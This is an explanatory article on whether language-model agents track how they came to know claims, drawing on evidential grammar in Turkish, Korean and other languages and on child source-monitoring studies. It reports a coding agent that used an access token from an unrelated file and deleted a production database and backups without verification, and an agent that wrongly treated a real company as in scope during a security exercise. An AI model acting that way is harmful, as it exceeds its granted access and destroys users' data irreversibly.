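# Do language model agents keep track of how they came to know each claim?

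## Five ways an agent can come by a claim

Language model agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. A language model is a system that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Agents search the web, run code, edit files and write to people. As an agent works, it picks up claims in different ways. It may read one in a test result and hear another from an engineer. Researchers began asking only recently whether agents keep track of that difference, but related ideas are older. Psychologists call the process by which people judge where a remembered item came from source monitoring, and many languages have evidentials, grammatical forms that show how a speaker knows something.

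A claim here is any statement that an agent writes down or acts on. An agent "holds" a claim if it does either, whether or not it has beliefs as people do.

### The parts of an agent

The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) defines an agent as a language model together with the components that let it perceive and change its surroundings. A user gives an instruction, and the agent then works in a loop. The model writes a plan and an action, the environment returns an observation, and the model reads that observation before choosing the next action. Most actions are tool calls, in which the model writes a short block of text in an agreed format that names a tool and its settings. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.

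A model's context is all the text it has available when it produces its next words, including the instructions, the conversation so far, tool outputs, messages from other agents and the model's own earlier reasoning. Two stores lie outside the context. One is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The model can produce many facts from its weights, but nobody can read those facts off as a list. The other is a memory store, a set of files or a database that outlasts the session. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents in which the program has the model summarize its observations and then files the summary, in plain sentences, among the agent's beliefs. Such an agent later reads back its own summary, and the original observations may be gone.

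### The five source types

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database from an old server to a new one overnight. By morning the agent holds five claims that bear on whether it can safely switch off the old server.

| Source type | How the agent came by the claim | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | Read directly in an observation the agent made, such as a log or a test result | The backup ended at 02:10 (the log has a line for it) |
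| Told | Asserted to the agent by a person, a document or another agent | The old server is unused (an engineer wrote this) |
| Inferred | Concluded by the agent from other claims | The transfer is complete (disk use has been falling) |
| Assumed | Taken as true without evidence so that the work could go on | The times in the log are in UTC |
| Recalled | Produced from what the model learned in training | The new database version supports a feature the company relies on |

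A claim is "recalled" only if the agent learned it in training. Research papers call this parametric knowledge. A claim the agent fetches from its memory store keeps the type it had when it was stored, so the backup time is still a "seen" claim a week later, provided the stored note has enough detail to show that the agent saw it.

An assumed claim can be hard to tell from a recalled one, because assumptions often grow out of training. An agent's training data describes many servers that log in UTC but contains nothing about this company's server. The agent recalls that servers often log in UTC, and assumes without checking that the company's log does too. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail in long tasks, describes this pattern as a false assumption of the "universal facts" kind, and adds that agents tend to commit to such assumptions early and reuse them for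 many steps without checking them again. If the log is in local time, two hours ahead of UTC, the backup logged as ending at 02:10 ended at 00:10 UTC. An agent that restores it and then replays only the changes made after 02:10 UTC loses two hours of customer records.

In a similar real case from April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that the agent had run into a credential problem in a test environment and found an access token in an unrelated file. The agent said afterwards that it had not checked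 whether the deleted storage volume's identifier was valid across environments.

Other researchers use different categories. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, tags each claim as parametric, retrieved, inferred or told. This scheme separates documents from users, whereas the five types put both under told, and it has no tag for assumptions. Software assigns the tag according to the route that produced the answer, without asking the model. Cochinescu concedes that the boundary between parametric and inferred content is ambiguous. A model that answers "yes, version 16 supports that" may have seen the statement in training or inferred it from what it learned about version 15. A memory system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) does label assumptions, as well as direct claims, reported claims, intentions and advice.

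### Reading a report

The hardest distinction to draw is between what an agent has seen and what it has been told. A language model takes in text, and *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) points out that any tool's output must be converted to text before the model can use it. The log line and the engineer's message therefore reach the model in the same form. Models that also accept images still face a version of this problem. If "seen" required direct contact with the server, nothing the agent learned about it would count as seen.

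We can resolve this by separating the two claims that the engineer's message gives the agent. The agent has seen that the engineer wrote "the old server is unused", and it has been told that the old server is unused. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, includes this distinction in its rules for what may enter the record. An authenticated message can support an attributed report but never a direct observation. An observation requires a check on the device and the path by which it captured the data.

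Claims should be sorted by how their text came to be written, not by the channel they arrive through. Suppose the engineer leaves a file on the server containing the same sentence, and the agent opens it with the tool it used to read the log. Both texts are now tool outputs, but the file is still a statement by the engineer. The backup program wrote its log line because the backup ended, and the line would have been different if the backup had ended at 03:00. A script that prints "transfer OK" whatever happens is harder to classify, because its output looks like a reading but reflects only what the script's author expected.

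*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this more exact with a definition from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. Let S be the set of possible states of the environment, and let σ be the states in S that could have produced what the agent observed. A claim φ is the set of states in which it is true. If σ ⊆ φ, the observation settles the claim. If σ and φ have no state in common, the observation refutes it, and otherwise the claim stays open. The log line settles the claim that the backup program recorded an end at 02:10. Whether anyone can restore the backup stays open, because a server with a corrupt backup could have produced the same line. The engineer's message settles what the engineer wrote but leaves the state of the server open. An agent that reports "I have seen that we have a good backup" has therefore combined an observation with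 an inference and labelled the result an observation, the stronger of the two types.

Philosophers have long disputed whether being told is a separate way of knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces one side, reductionism, back at least to David Hume. On one version of it, a hearer who rightly believes a friend has perceived that the friend said something, remembers that what people say has mostly turned out true, and infers that it is true this time. "Told" would then reduce to the other types. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, answer that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. The dispute is unresolved, but an agent needs the category either way, because the claim about the old server depends on the engineer in a way that the backup time does not. An agent that files that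 claim under "seen" no longer knows whom to ask about it.

The engineer may also have heard the claim from somebody else. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, a set of tests for research agents, distinguish testimony, a report from a source that directly established the fact, from hearsay, which has passed through at least one intermediary who did not. The two differ in lineage, the path from the original observation through every retelling to the present claim. "The engineer told me" could describe either. An early version of the test instructions defined "told" as hearing something from a specific named person, so every relayed claim with a known teller counted as first-hand, and models that followed the definition faithfully appeared to fail. The researchers found the mistake in an audit and corrected it. Faulty questions like this one cause some apparent failures of source tracking.

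### Certainty, truth and reliability

Ranking the five types, with "seen" at the top and "assumed" at the bottom, treats four separate things as one.

Certainty is how firmly the agent holds or states the claim. A model can be nearly sure of something it recalls and quite unsure of something it inferred, or the reverse. Cochinescu's design keeps certainty and source as separate inputs. At a confidence of 0.9, its rule lets the agent state a recalled claim flatly but requires it to hedge an inferred one with a word such as "probably". The rule is debatable, but a system that stored only a confidence score could not implement it.

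A claim's truth depends on what happened on the server, so even a seen claim can be false. If the server's clock runs an hour slow, the backup did not end at 02:10, even though the agent saw that time in the log. An agent can also infer something false from true premises. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) cites a Claude agent that wrongly inferred, during an authorized security exercise, that a real company was part of it. The agent based this on two true premises, that the company's name resembled the fictional target's and that its systems were accessible from the exercise network.

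The strength of testimony as evidence depends on how reliable its source is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares hearing last night's score from a friend who is a dependable sports reporter with hearing it from a stranger. The friend's word gives the hearer much better grounds for belief. He and Yu note that a cryptographic signature shows who wrote a message but not whether the writer is honest or accurate. The engineer's account may be authentic, but the engineer may have left the database team in March and no longer have current information.

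### Four tests that are easy to confuse

Asking whether an agent "keeps track of" its sources involves at least four questions. The claim that the old server is unused can serve as an example.

A model *represents* the source type if its internal activations differ depending on whether it was told a claim or saw the evidence itself. Researchers typically test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations. The model *weighs* the source type if changing only that type changes what the agent concludes or does. For example, it might switch the server off after checking the connections itself, but not on the engineer's word. It *reports* the type correctly if, when asked how it knows, it answers that an engineer said so. It *preserves* the type if it includes the source when restating the claim, so the handover note should read "the engineer says the old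 server is unused", not just "the old server is unused".

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues give a clear case of agents that can report information but don't use it when they act. The agents received requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and their search returned one reservation together with a count of two. Of 36 earlier agents from many vendors, 23 went ahead in more than half of their runs. Most agents could state the count when asked separately, and most of those still acted in at least a quarter of runs. The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, which the researchers ran in October 2026, opened the second record every time and never acted. The test concerns how agents use evidence in view more than how they treat different types of source.

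Jiao and colleagues found a similar split for lineage, and a further one for preservation. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could recognize weak sourcing when asked, but its prose usually left that judgment out. The scenarios present five web pages that repeat an invented fact, such as the founding year of a fictional town, and that all trace back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum guess. Asked directly about the sources, GPT-4o marked 97 of 100 such cases as weak or circular, yet its ordinary answers presented 72 of the 100 claims as established. When it first wrote a summary and then answered from the summary alone, it presented 76 as established. Attaching its own verdict to the summary as a separate label reduced that number to 3.

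A model can also preserve a label without weighing anything. Jiao and colleagues gave four cheaper models a summary plus a verdict from Claude Opus 4.8, and the models called none of the 400 weak claims established. When the verdicts came from a deliberately poor judge, the same four models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 cases where the label was wrong. They were following the label, which is useful in a pipeline but doesn't show that they judged the sources.

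An agent can appear to weigh its sources when it is responding to their wording. In the main scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 2 of 100 weak claims and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none. In a second experiment, every page had the same neutral wording, and only the citations between pages showed whether they shared an origin. Haiku then accepted 68 of the 100 claims that rested on a single origin, and Sonnet accepted 53. Their earlier caution had come from the way the weak page was written. A test that varies source and wording together cannot show which of them an agent is responding to.

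Representation is the hardest test to judge from behaviour. If a probe can read "told" off the activations, the information is in the network, but later steps of the computation may ignore it. A correct source report doesn't require a stored trace of the source either, because an agent asked how it knows the backup time can reread the log in its context. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how to record what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class an agent's statements about its own sources as "declared" links. These are the weakest kind, below links that the surrounding software logs as they happen. They point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use. The PocketOS agent's much-quoted admission, "I guessed instead of verifying", is also a declared link. The model wrote it after the deletion, when the founder asked why it had deleted the data. The question and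 the record of its commands may well have been enough to produce that sentence, whatever had happened in the network nine seconds before the database was gone.

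## How languages mark the source of a claim and how children learn to

An English sentence can be complete without showing how the speaker knows it. "The backup ended at 02:10" is correct English whether the speaker read the log, heard about it at lunch or is guessing. To mention the source, speakers have to add words such as "I saw that" or "apparently". About a quarter of the world's languages have grammatical forms for this, called evidentials, and in some of those languages speakers can't make a grammatical statement about the past without choosing one. Evidentials are the closest thing people have to a compulsory source label. Linguists still disagree about what evidentials mean, and psychologists disagree about whether using them helps people remember where a claim came from.

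### What the markers look like

Turkish speakers choose between two past-tense endings, -DI and -mIş, depending on how they learned of the event. (The capitals stand for sounds that change to suit the rest of the word.) Both *Ali geldi* and *Ali gelmiş* mean that Ali came, but a speaker who watched him arrive says *geldi*, while one who heard about it from a neighbour or inferred it from his coat in the hall says *gelmiş*.

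Other languages distinguish more kinds of source. *Evidentiality in Language and Cognition* (Papafragou, Li and colleagues, 2006) gives examples from Quechua as spoken in Peru and Tuyuca as spoken in Colombia.

| Language | Form | Translation | How the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | gel-di | He came | Saw it |
| Turkish | gel-miş | He came | Heard about it or inferred it |
| Quechua | wañu-nqa-paq-mi | It will die | "I assert" |
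| Quechua | wañu-nqa-paq-shi | It will die | "I was told" |
| Quechua | wañu-nqa-paq-chi | It will die | "Perhaps" |
| Tuyuca | díiga apé-wi | He played soccer | Saw him play |
| Tuyuca | díiga apé-ti | He played soccer | Heard the game and him, but didn't see it |
| Tuyuca | díiga apé-yi | He played soccer | Saw evidence that he had played |
| Tuyuca | díiga apé-yigi | He played soccer | Got it from someone else |
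| Tuyuca | díiga apé-hĩyi | He played soccer | It is reasonable to assume so |

The Tuyuca set comes close to the source types that matter for an agent. It has forms for told, inferred and assumed claims, and it separates what the speaker saw from what the speaker observed in another way, such as by hearing a match through a wall. It has no separate form for "recalled" claims. Most adults know that whales are mammals but have no idea who told them. Few grammars have a separate marker for that kind of knowledge, though Lojban, an invented language, has one for things a speaker knows by culture.

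Willett (1988) provides one of the two standard ways of sorting these systems. He surveyed 32 languages and sorted their markers by meaning. He found three main sources: perception, reports from others and reasoning, with the last two grouped as indirect. Finer distinctions nearly always subdivide one of the three. Some languages, for example, mark seeing and hearing differently, or second-hand and third-hand reports. Papafragou and colleagues point out that many other sources never get a marker, among them divine revelation, parental advice and gut feeling.

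Aikhenvald (2004) sorted systems for marking the source of a claim by the number of choices they give a speaker. Eastern Pomo, a language of California, has four. The verb "burned" takes one ending if the speaker felt the burn, another if they inferred it from the circumstances, a third if they heard about it and a fourth if they saw it happen. Such large systems are rare. The most common kind has two terms, one for reported claims and one for everything else, so a speaker uses the same form for something seen, inferred or assumed. If grammars reflect which source people most want to distinguish from the others, people most want to separate what they were told from what they learned in other ways.

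English speakers can express every distinction in the table, but they seldom do. Ünal and Papafragou, in *Evidentials, information sources, and cognition*, discuss a 2016 experiment in which adults described photographs. Half of the photographs showed an event under way, such as a woman blowing bubbles, and half showed only its aftermath, such as a woman next to some floating bubbles. The English speakers never mentioned how they knew what had happened. Turkish speakers used -DI for 73% of the events they saw and -mIş for 64% of those they inferred.

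Children show the same gap. In *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?*, Kandemirci, Theakston and colleagues (2023) let three- and four-year-olds play with a bag of toys, took it away, and brought back a duplicate in which some toys were broken or had paint on them. They then waited for the children to comment. On average, the Turkish-speaking children used -mIş for 64% of the changes they noticed. Only five of the 50 English-speaking children marked any comment as an inference, all by saying "I think".

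### Source or commitment?

In the Quechua examples, "I was told" names the source of the claim, but "I assert" and "perhaps" express how committed the speaker is to it. The sentence is also about a death that hasn't happened yet, which nobody can have seen, so -mi can't mean "I saw this" there.

Linguists have argued for decades over what evidentials encode. Palmer (1986) and Kiefer (1994) treated them as part of epistemic modality, the area of grammar that expresses how likely or certain a speaker considers a claim, as "may" and "must" do in English. De Haan disagreed, arguing that speakers use an evidential to assert that they have evidence of some kind and a modal verb to evaluate that evidence. He compared the way evidentials locate an event to the way "this" and "that" place an object near the speaker or far away. Aikhenvald also separates evidentials from epistemic modality, because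 some languages have evidentials with no grammatical link to certainty.

In many languages, though, a speaker who adds the hearsay marker declines to vouch for the claim. French journalists do this with the conditional, as in *il aurait reconnu sa culpabilité* ("he has reportedly admitted his guilt"). The linguist Lev Michael recorded a case among speakers of Nanti, in the Peruvian Amazon, in which a mother was asked how her daughter had accidentally burned herself. She answered with a marker that means roughly "presumably", which distanced her from responsibility.

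Papafragou and colleagues describe a mechanism that accounts for much of this without making certainty part of the marker's meaning. Listeners generally rank direct evidence above indirect evidence, because an inference may rest on a bad premise and a report is only as reliable as the person who made it. They also expect speakers to give the best grounds they have. So when somebody says "I hear that it's raining", listeners conclude that the speaker hasn't looked outside. Their doubt comes from reasoning about why the speaker didn't choose a stronger form. This seems right for many cases, since a person can be completely sure of something a trusted doctor said and still report it as the doctor's word. The mechanism doesn't explain Quechua -chi, which seems to mean simply "perhaps".

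A similar dispute about Turkish affects how to interpret nearly every experiment in this field. Many researchers call -DI the direct evidential, but others hold that it is only a past tense and doesn't specify the speaker's source. Turkish speakers can use -DI to say that Atatürk was born in 1881 (*doğdu*), although nobody alive saw it, which supports the second view. The 73% in the photograph experiment fits both views, because people describing an event in front of them have no reason to choose -mIş. They would use -DI whether it meant "I saw this" or only marked the past tense.

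A better test is whether people accept the supposedly direct form for something they only heard about. Papafragou and colleagues ran such a test in Korean, where a statement ending in -e counts as direct and one ending in -tay as hearsay. Ten adults watched a puppet either witness an event or hear about it, then judged the puppet's report.

| What the puppet did | Adults who accepted -e | Adults who accepted -tay |
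|---|---|---|
| Saw the event | 100% | 15% |
| Heard about the event | 70% | 100% |

Participants nearly always rejected the hearsay ending, -tay, for something the puppet had seen, but they usually accepted the "direct" ending, -e, for something it had only heard about. In interviews afterwards, the adults who accepted this use of -e explained that the puppet trusted its informant and was simply stating a fact. For them, -e was an ordinary statement ending, and only -tay marked the source of a claim.

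-mIş, too, marks more than the source of a claim. Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013), in *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?*, list four situations that call for it. Speakers use it when they report an inference, when they report hearsay, when something surprises them (even if they are looking at it), and when they tell jokes, folktales or dreams.

If -DI and -e are defaults, a sentence with either one has no source label, which is different from having the label "seen". Designers of agent memory can also confuse the two if they make a source field compulsory and set it to "seen" by default.

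### When a hearer passes the claim on

An evidential marks how the current speaker learned a claim. A hearer who repeats the claim has to replace the evidential, because the hearer learned the claim differently.

Papafragou and colleagues used this to test Korean children aged three to five. Through hidden loudspeakers, a toy duck and a toy raccoon told the child what they had done the day before, always with the ending -e. The duck might say that it had fought with its friends. The experimenter pretended not to understand the animals and asked the child to pass the news on. The duck was there for the fight, but the child only heard about it, so the child had to change -e to -tay. Three-year-olds did so in 57% of their reports and kept -e in about 38%. Four-year-olds used -tay 74% of the time and five-year-olds 84%.

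A child who keeps -e presents a story told by a duck as plain fact. The child could be copying the ending or falling back on the most frequent one in the language. A companion task leaves both explanations open. In it, the puppet Elmo garbled something the child had just said, and the child had to correct him from their own experience. For example, Elmo announced, with -tay, that Suzie had kicked her ice cream yesterday. None of the children repeated Elmo's -tay, and most switched to -e, but a child who uses -e for nearly everything would have done the same.

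Even when a speaker gets the change right, some information is lost. If a child says "The duck fought with its friends" with the ending -tay, the experimenter can tell that the child heard this from somebody, but no longer whether that person was there. If the experimenter then tells a colleague, the correct ending is again -tay, so the colleague can't distinguish third-hand news from second-hand. The ending marks only the last step in how the claim was passed on, so it doesn't show the distinction between testimony and hearsay that Jiao and colleagues drew for research agents. Southeastern Tepehuan, spoken in Mexico, has two reportative forms, but most systems have one. A Korean speaker who wants to keep the earlier steps has to spell them out, as an English speaker would.

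### How children find out how they know

In 1988 the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Peter Graf published an experiment that many others have since adapted. Children of three, four and five learned what was in a drawer by looking inside, being told by the experimenter, or working it out from a clue. The experimenters then asked them how they knew, both immediately and after a delay. The youngest children had the most trouble. Some of them named the right source at first but could no longer do so after the delay. Kandemirci and colleagues, who used the same method with paper bags, left out the delayed question because children under five can't reliably answer it. A three-year-old who can't answer "How do you know?" often does better when given choices, such as "Did you see it, did I tell you, or did you work it out from a clue?"

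Matsui et al. (2006) describe an experiment by O'Neill and Gopnik (1991) in which preschoolers identified an object inside a tunnel by touching it, looking at it or listening to a description. Three-year-olds generally knew what the object was but couldn't explain how they had found out.

Later researchers explained this differently. *What children know about the source of their knowledge without reporting it* reports three experiments with 37, 30 and 59 children aged three to five. Each child had two kinds of contact with a hidden toy, only one of which was useful. For example, a child might see a toy that differed from the others only in colour, and also hear its colour from an experimenter who had felt it but not seen it. Many children then gave the wrong answer to "How do you know?", though they could say accurately who had seen the toy and who had felt it. They remembered the information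 they needed to answer correctly, but failed to work out which event had produced their knowledge.

Children take longest to understand inference as a source of knowledge. Ünal and Papafragou describe a task by Sodian and Wimmer (1987) in which someone moved balls of a single colour from a transparent container into an opaque one. Six-year-olds, but not four-year-olds, understood that a person who knew about the move could tell the colour of the hidden balls without looking. Children are still learning about different kinds of inference well into primary school.

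### Learning to use the markers

Children use evidentials at two, which is odd given how late all this comes. Turkish children start using -DI between about one and a half and two, and add -mIş a few months later. Choi (1995) recorded three Korean children over time and heard both -e and -tay by the time they were two.

Turkish children's early use of the endings doesn't show that they have grasped the contrast. *Looking at the evidence in visual world* notes that young children mostly use them for things they perceive directly or for present states, where they hardly have to choose between endings. To test that choice, Ayhan Aksu-Koç (1988) acted out stories for children aged three and up, letting them either watch the crucial event, such as a balloon popping, or see only the popped balloon. When they retold the stories, they chose between -DI and -mIş consistently only after the age of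 four. She also had a doll report an event with one ending or the other, and asked the children whether the doll had seen the event or heard about it. Even at six, children didn't answer consistently, although they did better with -DI.

Ozturk and Papafragou (2016) gave Turkish children aged five to seven parallel tasks with and without evidentials. The children watched videos in which they saw an event, heard a character talk about it, or saw only its result. They mastered -DI before -mIş, in both speaking and understanding. In the tasks without evidentials, they were also better at recognising seeing as a source than hearsay or inference. Some could identify a source in those tasks while still having trouble with its marker, which suggests that children grasp the concept first and then learn which grammatical form expresses it.

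The most detailed numbers are for Korean. Papafragou and colleagues tested 32 three-year-olds and 32 four-year-olds. In one game, a cartoon character looked inside a box, and a second character was told in a whisper what was in another box. A curtain then hid them both, and a voice said "There is a balloon inside the box", ending in either -e or -tay. The child had to say who was speaking. The three-year-olds were right 59% of the time and the four-year-olds 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Korean adults made no mistakes. In a second game, one character said with -e that a cat was behind a curtain, and another said with -tay that it was a puppy. Adults always believed the -e speaker, while the children chose more or less at random.

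The same children were good at keeping track of sources when no endings were involved. They looked into hiding places in a doll's house or heard from the experimenter what was there, and then answered "How did you know? Did you look? Did I tell you?" Three-year-olds got 81% right and four-year-olds 96%. In another task, one puppet looked inside a cupboard and another only kicked it, and the children had to say which puppet knew what was hidden. Three-year-olds got 64% right and four-year-olds 85%.

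| Ability | Turkish-speaking children | Korean-speaking children |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the markers | Around 2 | Around 2 |
| Using the right marker in experiments | Consistent after 4 | Hearsay marker in 57% of retellings at 3, 84% at 5 |
| Saying how they know something, without evidentials | Around 4 | 81% correct at 3, 96% at 4 (seeing and hearing only) |
| Working out a speaker's source from the marker | Not consistent at 6 | Close to guessing at 3 and 4 |

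Children normally understand a form before they can produce it, so the reverse order here needs explaining. Papafragou and colleagues suggest two reasons. Children who are speaking have to consider only their own evidence, whereas the comprehension tasks ask about someone else's. The tasks also require children to reason explicitly about an ending that they may overlook in ordinary talk, where the content is more interesting. The researchers tried to remove the second difficulty with a simpler game, in which children rewarded a puppet for good reports and pinched its nose for silly ones, but three- and four-year-olds still accepted the wrong ending as readily as the right one. At least at this age, children who use source markers correctly may not understand them when other people use them.

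### Does compulsory marking make people better at tracking sources?

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that marking the source of a claim in grammar helps speakers notice it. He wrote that English speakers say both "I see that it is red" and "I see that it is new", and have to stop and think before they notice that they inferred the newness. Hopi speakers use different forms for the two, and Whorf believed that this habit lets them see the difference without effort. The idea is reasonable, since a Turkish speaker chooses between -DI and -mIş thousands of times a year, which seems like good practice.

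Tosun and colleagues tested adults in 2013. Participants read 30 sentences on a screen for three seconds each and thought the experimenters were timing their reading. In Turkish, half of the sentences ended in -DI and half in -mIş. In English, half were plain ("Mary missed her flight") and half had an adverb such as "reportedly" or "allegedly". After a five-minute rest, participants took a surprise test with 30 old sentences and 30 new ones. They saw both versions of each sentence and had to pick the one they had read or answer "new". In a second experiment, 27 people who spoke Turkish and English took a similar test in both languages.

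The table shows how often participants picked the right version of the sentences they recognised. The last column is the simple average of the two before it.

| Group | Direct or plain version | Indirect version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish speakers without English | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| Turkish–English bilinguals, in Turkish | 67% | 40% | 53% |
| English speakers | 62% | 66% | 64% |
| Second experiment, bilinguals in Turkish | 65% | 42% | 54% |
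| Same bilinguals in English | 64% | 68% | 66% |

This is the opposite of what Whorf would have predicted. When Turkish speakers recognised a -mIş sentence, they misremembered it as a -DI sentence more than half the time. Tosun and colleagues conclude that compulsory marking favours first-hand claims in memory, and that speakers trust other claims less and so pay less attention to them.

The averages suggest that participants tested in Turkish picked -DI often rather than remembering it especially well. They had two versions to choose from, so guessing would score 50%, and they averaged barely more than that. Picking -DI often raised their scores on -DI sentences and lowered them on -mIş sentences. Bilinguals who took the Turkish test second, when they presumably expected it, scored 72% on -DI and 37% on -mIş, against 57% and 48% for those who took it first, but their average was only about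 two points higher. The recognition scores, which also favoured -DI, have a similar flaw, because Tosun and colleagues counted every "first-hand" answer to an old sentence towards recognition of first-hand sentences, whichever ending the participant had read.

Turkish speakers favoured -DI only for sentences they had actually read. When they wrongly "recognised" a new sentence, they picked the two endings about equally often, so a habit of answering -DI doesn't fully explain the result. Perhaps they remembered the event in a sentence they had read, forgot the ending, and fell back on the ordinary past tense. If so, they had forgotten that the event was hearsay and recalled it as plain fact.

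Ünal and Papafragou also object that the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to grammar, and that the English test was easier because noticing whether a sentence contained "allegedly" is easier than remembering which of two short suffixes a verb had. The second experiment largely answers the objection about groups, since the same people showed the pattern in Turkish but not in English. The objection about adverbs is harder to dismiss. Tosun and colleagues reply that a conspicuous adverb should have made English speakers better at the indirect sentences than at the plain ones, and that it didn't. But in one of their own comparisons, between English speakers and the bilinguals who took the English test first, both groups did better on the indirect sentences, by 72% to 61%.

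Another result supports the idea that grammar has some influence. Bilinguals who learned English after age 12 correctly placed 57% of the indirect English sentences, compared with 74% for those who learned it earlier. The adverbs were the same for everyone, so they can't explain the difference. But the groups were small (11 late learners and 16 early ones), and the late learners also rated their spoken English lower.

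Testing whether grammar affects source memory itself requires a task without evidential sentences, and part of the 2016 photograph experiment used one. New groups of Turkish and English speakers looked at pictures of events and of their aftermath. Later they saw pictures that showed the events themselves in place of the aftermaths, and had to say whether they had seen each event before. Both groups were right about 70% of the time and made more mistakes when the aftermath had left little doubt about what had happened. Some participants could also answer "inferred". When they failed to identify an event as inferred, they reported having seen it, whichever language they spoke. This fits the standard theory of source monitoring, in which people judge a memory's origin from how it feels rather than from a stored tag. A lifetime of choosing between -DI and -mIş does not seem to change how people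 make that judgment.

Wording can still matter when people hear an account. *The role of culture and language in avoiding misinformation* (Aydın and Ceci, 2013) reports a pilot study in which the details Turkish adults recalled from an event depended on which verb ending the description used. Aydın and Ceci also tried to show that, among children aged four to six, a misleading second-hand account is less likely to override a first-hand one in Turkish than in English. The results leaned in that direction but weren't statistically significant.

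For children, the best-known evidence of an advantage comes from a Turkish study by Ögel (2007), which Aksu-Koç and colleagues discussed in 2009. Children learned new facts from two speakers and later had to say which speaker had told them what. Turkish four-year-olds scored 40.3%. English-speaking four-year-olds had scored 24.1% on a similar test, but in an earlier study by other researchers under different conditions, and Tosun and Vaid report that the difference had disappeared by age six. Within the Turkish group, children who used the hearsay form of -mIş well were also good at identifying the speaker. This is strange, as Ünal and Papafragou point out, because -mIş shows that somebody told the speaker something, but not who. On another task, children had to say whether they had seen, heard or inferred something. Their use of the endings made no difference there, even though the endings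 are supposed to mark exactly that distinction.

Lucas and colleagues (2013) compared children who spoke Turkish, English or Chinese. Turkish four-year-olds were best at working out which of two speakers gave reliable names for objects. They were also the only group to do better than chance on false-belief tasks, which require understanding that someone can believe something untrue. The researchers attributed these results to Turkish evidentials but did not measure whether the children knew them.

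Kandemirci and colleagues did measure it, and they make the most careful case for an effect of grammar. In 2019 they tested 50 Turkish-speaking and 50 English-speaking children with the paper bags and a set of false-belief tasks. Among the Turkish speakers, children who used -DI more were better at naming their sources, and those who were better at this also did better on the false-belief tasks. Turkish speakers also scored higher than English speakers on those tasks, with 2.7 points out of 5 against 2.1. The researchers infer that evidentials train children to track sources, which in turn helps them understand other people's beliefs.

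The study's own figures cast doubt on the first link. If evidentials trained source tracking, the Turkish speakers should have been better at it, but they scored 57% and the English speakers scored 61%. The -DI measure, which was the share of verbs with -DI when a child retold a story, is also doubtful. 66% of the children used -DI for every verb and 26% never used it, and at least some of those who never used it were telling the story in the present. If -DI is only a past tense, the measure shows only how much of the story each child told in the past. Use of -mIş, the undisputed evidential, had a correlation of exactly zero with source tracking.

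Other direct comparisons had the same result. Papafragou and colleagues gave their doll's-house tasks to 38 English-speaking children, who got 77% correct, not significantly different from the 81% for Korean children of the same ages. The Korean children who used -tay more were also better at tracking sources, even after the researchers controlled for age. But English-speaking children, who don't have -tay, improve between three and four just as Korean children do. Özkan, Ronfard and colleagues (2025), in *Turkish- and English-speaking 3-year-old children are sensitive to the evidential strength*, found that both groups weighed the strength of a claim's evidence in the same way when deciding whether to change their minds.

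The languages in these experiments have small systems for marking source, and Ünal and Papafragou leave open whether a large one such as Tuyuca's would have a larger effect. For Turkish and Korean, the evidence that grammar improves source tracking is weak. Having someone to argue with may matter more. In *Anticipating disagreement enhances source memory in English- and Turkish-speaking preschool children*, Baer, Langenhoff and colleagues asked 160 three- and four-year-olds how they knew something, and led some of them to expect a reply from a person who disagreed. Children who expected disagreement remembered having seen something themselves better than having heard about it. Their memory for what it looked like didn't change. English speakers showed the effect at four and Turkish speakers already at three, which may be slight evidence for Whorf's view that language influences thought.

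## How models read and weigh what they are told about a source

An agent often has some evidence of how reliable a claim is. The engineer who says the old server is unused may add "I checked this morning" or "someone on the old team told me", and the agent may have notes on how often that engineer has been right. These details should affect how much the agent relies on the claim. In experiments from 2026, most language models responded to such details, but unevenly. Several models could name the more reliable of two sources almost every time, yet made nearly the same choices when the sources swapped track records.

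### Trust and Turkish verb endings

Turkish speakers can show how much they trust a source by the verb ending they choose. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, gave 75 native speakers sentences with the last word missing. One began "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water", and another "According to the lady next door, the water". Both report secondhand information, so if the endings marked only the type of source, the hearsay ending -mIş would be equally common in both.

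| Source in the sentence | Ended in -DI | Ended in -mIş | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 48.5% | 23.1% | 28.4% |
| Less trusted | 36.5% | 33.9% | 29.5% |

Participants were more likely to use the ordinary Turkish past tense, -DI, for news from a source they trusted. Korean adults accepted a plain ending for hearsay for similar reasons, so speakers of both languages can present a trusted report as fact.

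Karakaş and Şimşek also gave 200 sentences of this kind to ten models. Most of the models were small, several had extra training in Turkish, and one was a Turkish astrology chatbot. The researchers used three formats, asking for the missing word, for a missing word in the past tense, or for a choice between the -DI and -mIş forms of one word.

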